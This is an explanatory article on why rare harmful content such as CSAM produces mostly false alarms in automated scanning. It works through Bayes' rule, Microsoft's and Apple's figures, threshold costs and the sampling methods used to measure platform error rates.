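# Base rates and context in the automated detection of rare harmful content

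## Screening terms and the path from scan to penalty

Online platforms and AI companies run automated detectors over the photographs, videos, messages and chatbot conversations that pass through their services. The detectors search for rare, seriously harmful material, such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos of that abuse. A positive result can lead a company to delete a file, close an account or report a person to the police.

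Suppose a service scans one billion items in a day, and 1,000 of them are seriously harmful. If its detector flags 99% of the harmful items and wrongly flags only one harmless item in a thousand, the service receives 990 correct alarms and about one million false ones. A person or another system has to tell them apart before the service penalizes a user for a family photograph or a piece of fiction.

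### Screening and diagnosis

Medicine has dealt with this problem for much longer and has clearer terms for it. Screening means testing people or items that nobody has reason to suspect, while diagnosis means testing where a suspicion already exists. The classic definition of screening, from a 1951 conference of the US Commission on Chronic Illness, is "the presumptive identification of unrecognized disease or defect" by means of rapid tests. It adds that a screening test "is not intended to be diagnostic" and that people with positive findings must go to a physician for diagnosis. Wilson and Jungner (1968) adopted this definition for the World Health Organization in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*. The British government's guide, *NHS screening explained*, compares screening to a sieve that most people pass through. Those who stay in it have a higher chance of having the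 condition, and the health service offers them further investigation.

*Screening tests* (Newman and Kohn, 2019) explains that doctors generally run diagnostic tests on sick people to find the cause of their symptoms, whereas screening tests go mostly to healthy people who probably do not have the disease. False positives therefore matter more in screening. The follow-up is also generally worse for the patient than the first test, as when a biopsy follows a scan. A detective who examines a suspect's phone is doing something close to diagnosis, while a platform that runs every upload through a detector is screening.

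Wilson and Jungner also distinguish mass screening, which covers a whole population, from selective screening of high-risk groups, and they reserve the word "surveillance" for screening repeated over a long period. Most content scanning is surveillance in this sense, because the same user's material goes through the detector week after week, and each pass brings a new chance of a false alarm. They also concluded from the American screening programs of the 1950s, and the papers behind them, that large numbers of fruitless referrals harm the public and damage its relations with the health agencies.

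### The two-by-two table

A flag is a detector's positive result, before anyone has confirmed it. Items fall into four groups, depending on whether they are harmful and whether the detector flagged them. The following table shows these groups for an invented batch of 1,000 items.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

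The basic measures are all fractions of these numbers:

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all scanned items (or of all accounts) that are truly harmful: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly harmful items that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless items that the detector leaves unflagged: 891 of 990, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags: 99 of 990, or 10%. It always equals one minus specificity.
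- Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 8 of 107, or about 7.5%.
- The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal occurs with harmful items than with harmless ones. For a flag from this detector it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8.

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate each use only one column of the table, so a tester can measure them on separate collections of harmful and harmless items. Precision uses the top row, which spans both columns, so it depends on how rare the harm is. *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* points out that a patient with a positive result wants to know the precision. So does a user with a flagged photograph. Bayes' rule gives the precision from the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

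Accuracy alone is a poor guide. The detector in the table classifies 899 of the 1,000 items correctly, or just under 90%, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

Usage varies between fields, and the phrase "false positives" causes the most confusion. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, put marketers' false positives at over 90%, meaning the share of advertisement recipients who do not buy. That share is one minus precision. The detector in the table above has a false-positive rate of 10%, but its one minus precision is 92.5%.

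### From scan to penalty

Between the scan and the penalty lies a chain of decisions, each of which works on what the step before it hands over.

| Step | Takes in | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Everything on the service | The items or accounts that the company chooses to scan |
| Detector | One item at a time | A score, or a match with a list |
| Threshold | The score | A yes or a no |
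| Flag | Each yes | A case for review, or for immediate action where no review exists |
| Review | The flagged item and any further evidence | A confirmed or dismissed case |
| Action | The confirmed case | A penalty, such as removal, account closure or a police report |
| Appeal | The user's objection | The penalty upheld or reversed |

Hash matching and classifiers are the two main kinds of detector. Hash matching compares a file's numerical fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files, so it finds only files that have already been catalogued. A classifier is a trained model that scores material, whether or not it has been catalogued, which is a harder task. *Unprovoked mass surveillance*, an article from the German technology publisher Heise, observes that to recognize new CSAM, a system must assess the age of the people in the picture and decide whether the scene shows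 a crime. A misuse monitor, which checks the inputs and outputs of an AI service for harmful use, has to rely largely on classifiers because almost every conversation is new text.

Computer security researchers made a similar distinction earlier. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) contrasts signature detection, which searches for the marks of known attacks, with anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a given user as suspect. Signatures miss new attacks and need frequent updating. A designer can broaden a signature to cover variants of an attack, but this produces more false alarms. File fingerprints involve the same tradeoff, since a looser match finds more altered copies but may also match unrelated files. The comparison between classifiers and anomaly detectors is less exact, because a classifier usually learns from examples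 of the harmful content and an anomaly detector doesn't have to.

The threshold is the score above which a detector flags an item. Raising it produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. At the lowest threshold the detector flags everything, which gives it perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 100%. Heise gives the example of a bank that tunes its fraud scanner to catch every possible attempt and ends up blocking too many legitimate transfers. Moving the threshold can change the overall error rate, because a given detector does not trade false alarms for misses one for one. The article therefore goes too far when it claims that this rate stays the same however the operator balances the two errors. A better detector can reduce both.

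Only flagged items go on to review and appeal. These stages can correct the 99 false positives in the table, but the two harmful items that the detector missed reach a reviewer only if a user reports them or an investigation of another case leads back to them. This gives a company a reason to set a low threshold and leave the sorting to second-stage review, a more careful test applied only to flagged items before any penalty. Harmful items make up about 7.5% of the reviewers' queue, compared with 1% of the original batch. A low threshold also gives reviewers more work, most of it on harmless items. Based on studies of operators in power stations and factories, Axelsson thought that most people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time, though he knew of no experiments on the question in computer security. An appeal comes last, and the user must start it. The overturn rate is the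 share of appealed decisions that are reversed.

A detector usually scores an item, but the heaviest penalties apply to an account, and the two units give different error rates. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless photograph in 10,000, and its errors are independent, a user who uploads 2,000 harmless photographs in a year has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag. Often the errors are not independent, and a doctor who photographs the same skin condition every week may get the same false flag every week. Axelsson faced a version of this problem, which he called the unit of analysis. He grouped his log records in tens and acknowledged that a fuller study would need different units for different kinds of attack.

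Context blindness is a detector's inability to separate harmful from harmless uses of the same material when the item is its only input. A picture of a naked child may record abuse, or a parent may have taken it for a pediatrician, and the image alone may not show which. A context signal is evidence from outside the flagged item that can settle the question, such as the surrounding conversation, the purpose or the account's history.

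### The base-rate argument before content scanning

Psychologists have long documented the mistake of reading a test's sensitivity as its precision. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, noticed it among their own colleagues, and *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* later tested this observation experimentally. The mistake is called "base-rate neglect" or the "base-rate fallacy" because anyone who makes it ignores the base rate.

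The best-known demonstration of base-rate neglect comes from medicine. Researchers told physicians that a disease affects one person in 1,000 and that a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%, then asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. The answer is about 2%. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, report that 18% of the physicians got it right and 45% answered 95%. In a later study that put the problem in whole numbers, with 50 of every 1,000 healthy people testing positive, 72% of participants answered correctly. Johnson and Tubau also record objections to base-rate neglect as a general explanation, since the typical errors change with the wording of the question and some people answer with the base rate alone. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*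 found that resident physicians, attending physicians and nurse practitioners or physician assistants all overestimated the probability of disease.

Axelsson applied the argument to computer security. He imagined a small installation that writes one million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of alarms would be correct even if the detector caught every intrusion. Cutting the sensitivity to 70% lowers that figure only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it from 66% to about 2%. He concluded that how well such systems suppress false alarms limits their usefulness. In the published tests he reviewed, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allowed. He made clear that the base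 rate was his own assumption, but even with a considerably higher one, the worst of those detectors would still have produced mostly false alarms.

Later experience has supported his view. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, built a detector for malicious commands that averaged 99.4% accuracy in testing. But it produced far more false positives than Stamp had expected on a live stream of commands from client machines, and he advised against letting such a system raise alerts without at least some further filtering. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring the alarms makes the system useless.

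The argument reached a wider public after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when American agencies considered searching large databases for patterns that might identify terrorists. In the essay *Data Mining for Terrorists*, the security expert Schneier (2006) contrasted this with uses such as detecting credit-card fraud, where a false alarm leads only to a phone call. Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, added that fraud detection can draw on thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks are few and each differs from the last. They gave the example of a disease that affects one American in 1,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time. Testing all 300 million Americans would find 297,000 of the sick and send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. Jonas and Harper also described a list of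 1,200 suspects, five of them hijackers, that a data company's owner compiled after the attacks, when the hijackers' methods were already known.

Kim Taipale, who directed a technology policy center, answered them before a Senate committee. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) accepted the arithmetic and gave a starker example, in which a 99.9% accurate classifier searches the same population for 3,000 terrorists and flags 2,997 of them along with 299,997 innocent people. He objected to the assumption that there is only one test and that everyone who fails it faces serious consequences. He argued that real systems work in stages, each examining only what the previous one flagged, and that a flag should open an investigation and never serve as proof of guilt. He also thought investigators could find patterns in the more common activities that precede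 an attack, such as identity theft and money transfers.

This reply depends on the later stages being accurate and not themselves harming innocent people, and Taipale conceded that only research on working systems could show whether the drawbacks were acceptable. In *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), the National Research Council agreed with the critics about patterns. It found that data mining had proved useful against consumer fraud but was less helpful against terrorism, because so little was known about which patterns indicate terrorist activity. The council warned that even well-managed programs were likely to return significant rates of false positives, especially if they were highly automated.

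In Europe the same reasoning entered the debate over scanning private messages for CSAM. Heise reports that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the political scientist Vera Wilde think lawmakers are wrong to ask what error rate is tolerable, since even a rate of 0.001% can do great damage across a whole population. Wilde also cautions that tests often perform better in the laboratory than in the field, and that determined adversaries can make a test miss more than its stated error rate implies. Besides rarity, she names two conditions under which mass screening fails: confirming a result carries high costs or risks, or no scientific test can confirm it. Results are easier to confirm in content scanning than in the search for future terrorists, because a reviewer can open a flagged file and will often see at once whether it shows abuse. But looking at the file may not be enough when the answer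 depends on a person's age or the purpose of a picture.

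## How rarity determines what share of flags is correct

Bayes' rule, which gives a detector's precision from the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, follows from simple counting. Suppose a service scans N items, of which a share p is harmful, with a detector that has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f. Among the pN harmful items the detector flags a share s, which makes psN correct flags. Among the (1 − p)N harmless items it flags a share f, which adds (1 − p)fN false ones. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision. N cancels out, which leaves:

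precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The size of the service has no effect on precision, although a larger service has more false flags. When harm is rare, 1 − p, the share of items that are harmless, is almost exactly one, and precision depends on how the false-positive rate f compares with ps, the share of all items that are both harmful and flagged. If the two are equal, half of the flags are correct. If f is a hundred times ps, about 1% are. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is very good when a tenth of the items are harmful, but nearly useless when one in a million is.

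### The odds form

The rule is easier to apply with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds, p / (1 − p), describe the population before the scan, and the likelihood ratio of a flag, s / f, describes the detector. In the invented batch of 1,000 items above, the prior odds were 10 to 990 and the likelihood ratio was 8. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 80 to 990, which is the same 7.5% precision as before. Any further independent evidence multiplies the odds again, so a second test or a context signal can make up for a weak first result.

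*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) works through a medical case involving a disorder about as rare as illegal images are on some services. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for the disorder, which affects roughly 1 baby in 250,000. The test was new, and none of the 13,000 babies screened before her had tested positive. If the test had perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 in 13,000, she had a 4.9% chance of having the disorder. Lowering the sensitivity to 90% reduces this only to 4.5%. A false-positive rate of zero, which the earlier results did not rule out, would have made the diagnosis certain. Follow-up tests showed that she was healthy.

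### A worked example from Microsoft's figures

In 2024 Microsoft scanned more than 9.6 billion images and videos on its messaging and email services worldwide and identified over 26,000 as CSAM, or about 2.7 per million. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives the same ratio for 2023. This ratio can serve as an illustrative base rate, but the true prevalence may be higher because Microsoft used hash matching, which cannot find uncatalogued material.

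If a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity scanned the same traffic, and the 26,000 items were all the harmful ones there are, it would flag 23,400 of them, along with 9.6 million harmless items. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 369,000 by the likelihood ratio of 900 gives odds of about 1 to 410 that a flagged item is harmful, or a precision of 0.24%. A reviewer who opened 400 flagged files a day would find roughly one harmful file. Perfect sensitivity would add 2,600 correct flags and raise the precision only to 0.27%.

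For half of the flags to be correct, there must be as many false flags as correct ones, 23,400 of each, which requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 410,000. A precision of 90% allows only 2,600 false flags, a rate of about 1 in 3.7 million. The classifier's actual rate of 1 in 1,000 is 3,700 times that.

The next table shows what happens to the same classifier when only the base rate changes.

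| Base rate | Precision at 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|
| 2.7 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% |

The last row shows why the European Commission's report is mistaken when it states that Thorn, an American developer of detection tools, can set its classifier to a precision of 99%, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The two figures can both be correct only if about one item in ten is CSAM. That may be true of a test collection or a suspect's hard disk, but the share in ordinary traffic is far lower.

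Base rates also differ between services. According to the same report, LinkedIn found one illegal image in 2024 among more than 22 million images and 2 million videos from the European Union. One image is too few for a firm estimate, but taken at face value it implies a base rate about 65 times lower than Microsoft's. A detector with 50% precision on Microsoft's traffic would have about 1.5% precision on LinkedIn's, so a company cannot assume that another company's measured precision applies to its own service.

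In *Chat Control or Child Protection?*, Anderson (2022) applied the argument to European proposals to scan text messages for grooming, the solicitation of children for sexual purposes. People in the EU send and receive about 10 billion messages a day, so even a false-positive rate of 0.001% would send 100,000 harmless messages to moderators daily. Anderson, a security engineer, thought that text-only filters could hardly get their error rates much below 5% to 10%.

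Anderson also criticized the Commission's arithmetic. In an internal document, the Commission had assumed 10% false positives and calculated them as a tenth of one million true hits, or 100,000. Anderson replied that the 10% applied to all messages, which would mean a billion false alarms a day. He is right if the 10% was a false-positive rate. If the Commission meant the share of flags that are wrong, its figure is roughly correct, but the detector would need to be very good, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, to raise so few false alarms in a day's traffic.

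### From items to accounts

A detector with a very low error rate can still wrongly flag many accounts. If it wrongly flags one harmless photograph in a million, an account with 10,000 harmless photographs has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag. A service with 100 million such accounts would wrongly flag about a million of them.

One remedy is for the service to act only after several matches. If the errors are independent, the number of false matches on such an account follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.01, and each additional match the service requires makes a false alarm hundreds of times less likely. The following table assumes that one account in 100,000 holds illegal material, and that these accounts hold enough to reach every threshold shown.

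| Matches required | Chance of flagging a harmless account | Share of flagged accounts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 17% |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million | 98% |
| 4 | 1 in 2.4 billion | over 99.9% |

Apple (2021) built this idea into a plan to scan photographs being uploaded to iCloud, its storage service. Software on the user's device would compare each picture with a list of known CSAM using NeuralHash, a perceptual hash, which is a fingerprint that stays the same or nearly the same when someone crops or resizes a picture. Apple's servers could not decrypt any results until an account had passed a set number of matches. Human reviewers would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching pictures before Apple closed the account.

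In Apple's test, NeuralHash produced 3 false matches among 100 million photographs. To be safe, Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and expected to start with a threshold of 30 matches, which would keep the risk of wrongly flagging any one account below one in a trillion. If errors are independent, that threshold achieves this even for a library of five million photographs. But it would have missed some offenders. Someone with 20 known images would never have reached it, and with a sensitivity of 90%, an account with exactly 30 would have reached it only about 4% of the time.

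False matches within a single family's album are not independent, which can make the calculation wrong. Parents may take dozens of nearly identical pictures of the same child in the same bath, and if one resembles an entry on the list, the others probably do too. In the extreme case, 10,000 photographs come in 333 bursts of about 30, and each burst either matches as a whole or not at all. At one chance in a million per burst, the account has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of 30 false matches, and requiring 30 matches is no safer than requiring one.

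Errors may also be more common for some subjects than others. The privacy organization Open Privacy objected that the public knew almost nothing about Apple's test photographs and that NeuralHash might not work equally well on all images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found evidence of this difference in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. Among 202,599 pictures without people, no two different pictures had the same NeuralHash value. Among the same number of celebrity portraits, 24 shared a value with a different picture, and heavy blurring raised this number to 588. Apple reproduced the results. These counts come from comparing the pictures in a collection with one another, so they are not false-positive rates against a list of illegal files, but they suggest that an album full of faces has a higher risk of false matches than Apple's average.

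An attacker could cause correlated errors on purpose by sending someone a batch of innocent pictures altered to match the list. The blog Educated Guesswork noted that Apple planned to catch such pictures with a second, independent hash before any human review. Apple withdrew the whole plan after strong criticism over privacy and security.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Where to set a detector's threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that a miss costs M, a false alarm costs F, and an item has a probability q of being harmful. Ignoring the item costs qM on average, and flagging it costs (1 − q)F. Flagging is therefore the better choice when:

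q / (1 − q) > F / M

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag every item whose probability of being harmful is above about 1 in 1,000. At Microsoft's base rate, an item reaches this probability if its score is about 369 times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the score must be 369,000 times as common among harmful items.

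No agreed figure exists for the harm of a missed case of child abuse, but the formula still explains why different purposes need different thresholds. A false flag that goes to a trained reviewer takes a few minutes of work and intrudes on the user's privacy, so a low threshold may be reasonable. A police report made without any review can greatly harm an innocent person. A company that considers a wrongful report nine times as bad as a miss should report only when the probability exceeds 90%. The European Commission describes how some providers set their tools to miss little and rely on human reviewers to filter out the extra false positives.

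This formula only works while reviewers can keep up. It treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but millions of them can delay review of the few urgent cases. In practice, the team may be too small to review everything flagged at the threshold the formula gives.

### Why accuracy and ROC curves mislead

Accuracy is an even worse guide on Microsoft's traffic than at a base rate of 1%. The classifier in the example would be 99.9% accurate on that traffic, while a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9997% accurate.

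Researchers often report a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Neither the curve nor the area depends on the base rate, so they are convenient for comparing detectors but do not show what share of flags will be correct.

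At Microsoft's base rate and a sensitivity of 90%, precision exceeds 50% only if the false-positive rate is below 1 in 410,000. On an ROC plot one meter wide, that range is less than three thousandths of a millimeter across, so the area under the curve depends almost entirely on performance at higher false-positive rates.

Two invented detectors show how the area under the ROC curve can mislead. Detector A catches half of the harmful items at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10 million and ranks everything else at random, so its area is 0.75. Detector B catches 90% of harmful items at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 99% at a rate of 1%, so its area is about 0.99. On Microsoft's traffic, A finds 13,000 harmful items with 960 false alarms, a precision of 93%. B, at its stricter setting, finds 23,400 with 9.6 million false alarms. A plot of precision against sensitivity would show the difference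 if the test data had a realistic base rate or the tester corrected for it.

### Scanning a suspected group

An operator can also raise precision without improving the detector, by scanning only a group in which harmful items are more common. As the table of base rates shows, the classifier from the Microsoft example has a precision of 47% in a group where 1 item in 1,000 is harmful.

Such a group is hard to find. Microsoft's traffic contained about 26,000 known harmful items, so a group with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 could include at most 26 million items, or less than 0.3% of the total, and it would be that large only if it contained all the harmful items. Whoever chooses the group must already know a great deal about where harmful items are concentrated.

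That knowledge may come from a user's report, a police investigation or an account's behavior. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022) give the example of a new account that contacts many apparent children, most of whom reject it. The account may belong to someone looking for victims, but it could equally be spam. Levy and Robinson argue that methods using only such data are severely limited for most kinds of child abuse.

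The choice of group can also change the false-positive rate. Selecting accounts with many photographs of children might raise the base rate, but it would also include parents and pediatricians, whose pictures a detector is most likely to mistake for abuse. Precision could then rise much less than the table suggests.

Anderson thought text scanning made more sense for an investigator who narrows a search step by step until the results are few enough to be useful. But he warned that when agencies search this way in secret, neither auditors nor the public can hold them to account. Targeted scanning also misses offenders whom nobody suspects, and general hash matching can find some of them.

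### Whether better detectors solve the problem

Better models solve this problem when their false-positive rate falls well below the base rate multiplied by the sensitivity. Where harm is fairly common, this takes only a moderate improvement. If 1 item in 100 is harmful and the sensitivity is 90%, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the precision from 48% to 90%. The same tenfold cut on Microsoft's traffic raises precision only from 0.02% to 0.24%.

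Farid (2019), in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, told the US Congress that AI was nowhere near good enough for automatic moderation. He had helped to develop PhotoDNA, the most widely used perceptual hash for CSAM, and put its expected error rate at about 1 in 50 billion. Facebook's latest system at the time for telling broccoli from marijuana was wrong about one time in ten. He concluded that AI would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude. Image classifiers have become much better since then, and the comparison was only a rough guide even in 2019, because it set a two-way sorting task against a matching tool.

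Hash matching still has an easier task than a classifier does. A family photograph matches only if its fingerprint happens to be close to one on the list, whereas a classifier may flag it because it looks like abuse.

If PhotoDNA's error rate were 1 in 50 billion, Microsoft could expect about one false match in five years. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no published method behind this figure. The same figure was among the requirements that Farid, Microsoft and the US clearinghouse for abuse reports set in 2008, before the tool existed. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared about 20 billion pairs of their celebrity portraits, PhotoDNA produced one false match at a strict setting and 32 at a looser one. The risk of a false match for a real photograph also grows with the length of the list, because the software compares the photograph with every entry.

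However, precision on Microsoft's traffic would still exceed 90% at a sensitivity of 90% even if the true false-positive rate were 10,000 times Farid's figure, or 1 in 5 million. Companies' reported results are consistent with high precision. In 2024 Google's reviewers rejected only 10 of 1,834 hash matches, according to the European Commission, whereas moderators at the social app Yubo took no action on 13% of flags for new CSAM and grooming. Levy and Robinson consider the workload from hash matching manageable and note that several independent checks precede any referral to the police.

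If someone adds a harmless picture to a hash-matching list by mistake, the system will wrongly flag it every time a user shares it, however exact the matching is. Microsoft's analysts therefore check the images behind the hashes that outside organizations supply. Apple planned to use only hashes that at least two child safety organizations, under different governments, had submitted independently.

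A classifier of new material that cannot see context may face a limit on precision that no amount of training can remove. Suppose that 1 harmless picture in 100,000 looks just like abuse to anyone who sees only the picture, and that all harmful pictures look the same way. In Microsoft's traffic, 96,000 harmless pictures would then be indistinguishable from the 26,000 harmful ones, and even a perfect image classifier could not exceed 21% precision without evidence from outside the picture.

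## Measuring error rates when violations are rare

The calculations so far took a detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate as given. In practice, a company has to estimate them from a sample of items labeled as harmful or not by people or another model. When harm is rare, some of these estimates require little labeling, and others require so much that they are barely practical.

### Why recall costs more than precision

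Precision is the easiest error measure to estimate because the flagged items are already in one place. Reviewers label a random sample of flagged items, and the share they confirm as violations is the estimate. If they confirm 900 of 1,000, the estimated precision is 90%, give or take about two percentage points at 95% confidence.

Estimating the false-positive rate on live traffic takes little extra work. Nearly every scanned item is harmless, so the rate is almost exactly the number of false flags divided by the number of items scanned. The company can count the scanned items automatically and estimate the number of false flags from the same sample.

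Recall also depends on the harmful items the detector missed, which are among those it left unflagged. In the Microsoft example, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would miss 2,600 harmful items among about 9.6 billion unflagged ones. A reviewer who opened unflagged items at random would need to check 3.7 million, on average, to find one harmful item.

Testers usually avoid this search by running the detector over a collection of known harmful files. This measures recall for that collection, which contains only material that somebody has already found.

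### How many labels a rare rate requires

Suppose reviewers label n randomly chosen items to estimate a base rate p. The relative standard error r is the typical size of the estimate's error as a fraction of p. The number of labels needed is:

n = (1 − p) / (pr²)

Estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 with a relative standard error of 10% requires a sample of about 100,000 items. For Microsoft's rate of 2.7 per million, it requires about 37 million. Either sample would contain about 100 harmful items, and the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on that number. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) gives similar figures for estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Getting within 20% of the rate requires 95,941 labels, and getting within 5% requires 1.5 million.

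A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each item would need about 50 working years to produce 37 million labels. Labeling CSAM can take longer because some organizations have every item checked three times, a practice that *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (2026) examines.

A different rule applies when a test produces no errors. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting no complications from an operation. The limit is 3/n because a classifier with false-positive rate f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of producing no false flags in n harmless items, and that chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n.

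To show that a false-positive rate is below one in a million, a tester therefore needs about 3 million harmless items with no false flags. If one is falsely flagged, the tester needs about 4.7 million. Confirming the figure of 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA would take 150 billion harmless images, or almost 16 years of traffic at Microsoft's 2024 volume. The rule also assumes that the items are independent and resemble the traffic the detector will scan, so a test on 3 million landscape photos would prove little about the error rate on family photos.

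### Sampling where violations are likely

A platform can reduce the number of labels it needs by sampling suspicious items more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains how YouTube uses this method, called importance sampling, to estimate the prevalence of videos that break its rules.

Suppose a platform shows a million posts in a day, all equally often, and 1,000 of them break a rule. A classifier puts 10,000 posts in a high-risk group that contains 900 of the violations, and the other 990,000 posts contain the remaining 100. A simple random sample of 10,000 posts from the whole million would include about 10 violations, so the estimated violation rate would have a relative standard error of 32%.

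The platform could instead sample 5,000 posts from each group. In the high-risk group, each sampled post would represent 2 posts, and reviewers would find about 450 violations. In the low-risk group, each would represent 198 posts, and reviewers would find one violation or none. Weighting each violation by the number of posts it represents gives an estimate of the total that is correct on average, and the relative standard error falls to 14% with the same 10,000 labels.

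Most of the remaining error comes from the low-risk group. In about 60% of such samples, reviewers would find no violations in that group, and the platform would conclude that its classifier had caught everything, although its true recall is 90%. If they found one violation, the estimated recall would be about 82%. Sampling suspicious posts more heavily improves estimates of prevalence much more than estimates of recall.

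Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that has run daily for over a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. It measures prevalence as a share of views, so a popular post counts for more than an obscure one. Each daily run has four steps:

1. The system gives every post that anyone viewed that day a weight, which depends on its number of views and on a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety classifiers. A small constant gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection.
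2. It draws a random sample in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.
3. A language model that can also interpret images labels each sampled post, following a prompt that policy experts have reviewed.
4. The system divides each sampled post's views by its selection probability, which undoes the oversampling.

If V is a post's number of views, π its selection probability, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate over the sampled posts is:

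prevalence = sum of (VY / π) / sum of (V / π)

The risk scores affect only which posts enter the sample. If the classifiers get worse, the estimate becomes less precise but remains unbiased.

In three policy areas, the share of violations in the samples was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times the share in samples drawn by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each area, Pinterest can detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5% relative to the average. The language model costs about 95% less per label than human review. On posts that experts had labeled, its accuracy was within about 3% of the human reviewers'.

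Pinterest keeps the absolute prevalence confidential, but such small detectable changes imply these violations are far more common than CSAM. At 2.7 per million, even an elevenfold increase would yield only about three violations in 100,000 labels. Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that daily estimates for very rare violations are imprecise and suggest larger samples or weekly averages.

Cheap labels also bring errors of their own. If the labeler has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is:

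true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (s − f)

In the example of a million posts, a labeler that wrongly marks one harmless post in 1,000 roughly doubles the measured prevalence. The correction can fix this if the platform knows f accurately. At a true prevalence of 2.7 per million, the same labeler would make the measured prevalence about 370 times too high. The correction would subtract two nearly equal numbers, so misjudging f by 1% of its value would cause an error almost four times the true prevalence, which more labels from the same model would not reduce.

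In the Vilnius University master's thesis *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, Leipus (2026) simulated the whole process with imperfect classifiers and moderators. Targeted sampling made the estimates less variable, but it could bias them when the error rates or thresholds did not suit the true prevalence.

### A recall estimate for the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it does not define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should interpret the term as precision and recall. They tested a simple filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter, which removes any comment containing one of ten keywords, was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

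Their method for estimating recall first multiplies the number of removals by the precision to get the number of correct removals. To estimate the misses, they use a second classifier to score everything the filter left up, then divide it by score into groups of equal size. Reviewers label a small pilot sample from each group. Most of the remaining labels come from groups where the pilot found a mixture of violations and harmless comments, since a group that is almost entirely harmless adds less uncertainty. An average over the groups gives the violation rate among unflagged comments.

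The keyword filter correctly removed about 33,000 comments and missed about 67,000, so the true violation rate among the remaining comments was 4.1%. In the best case, the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate this rate.

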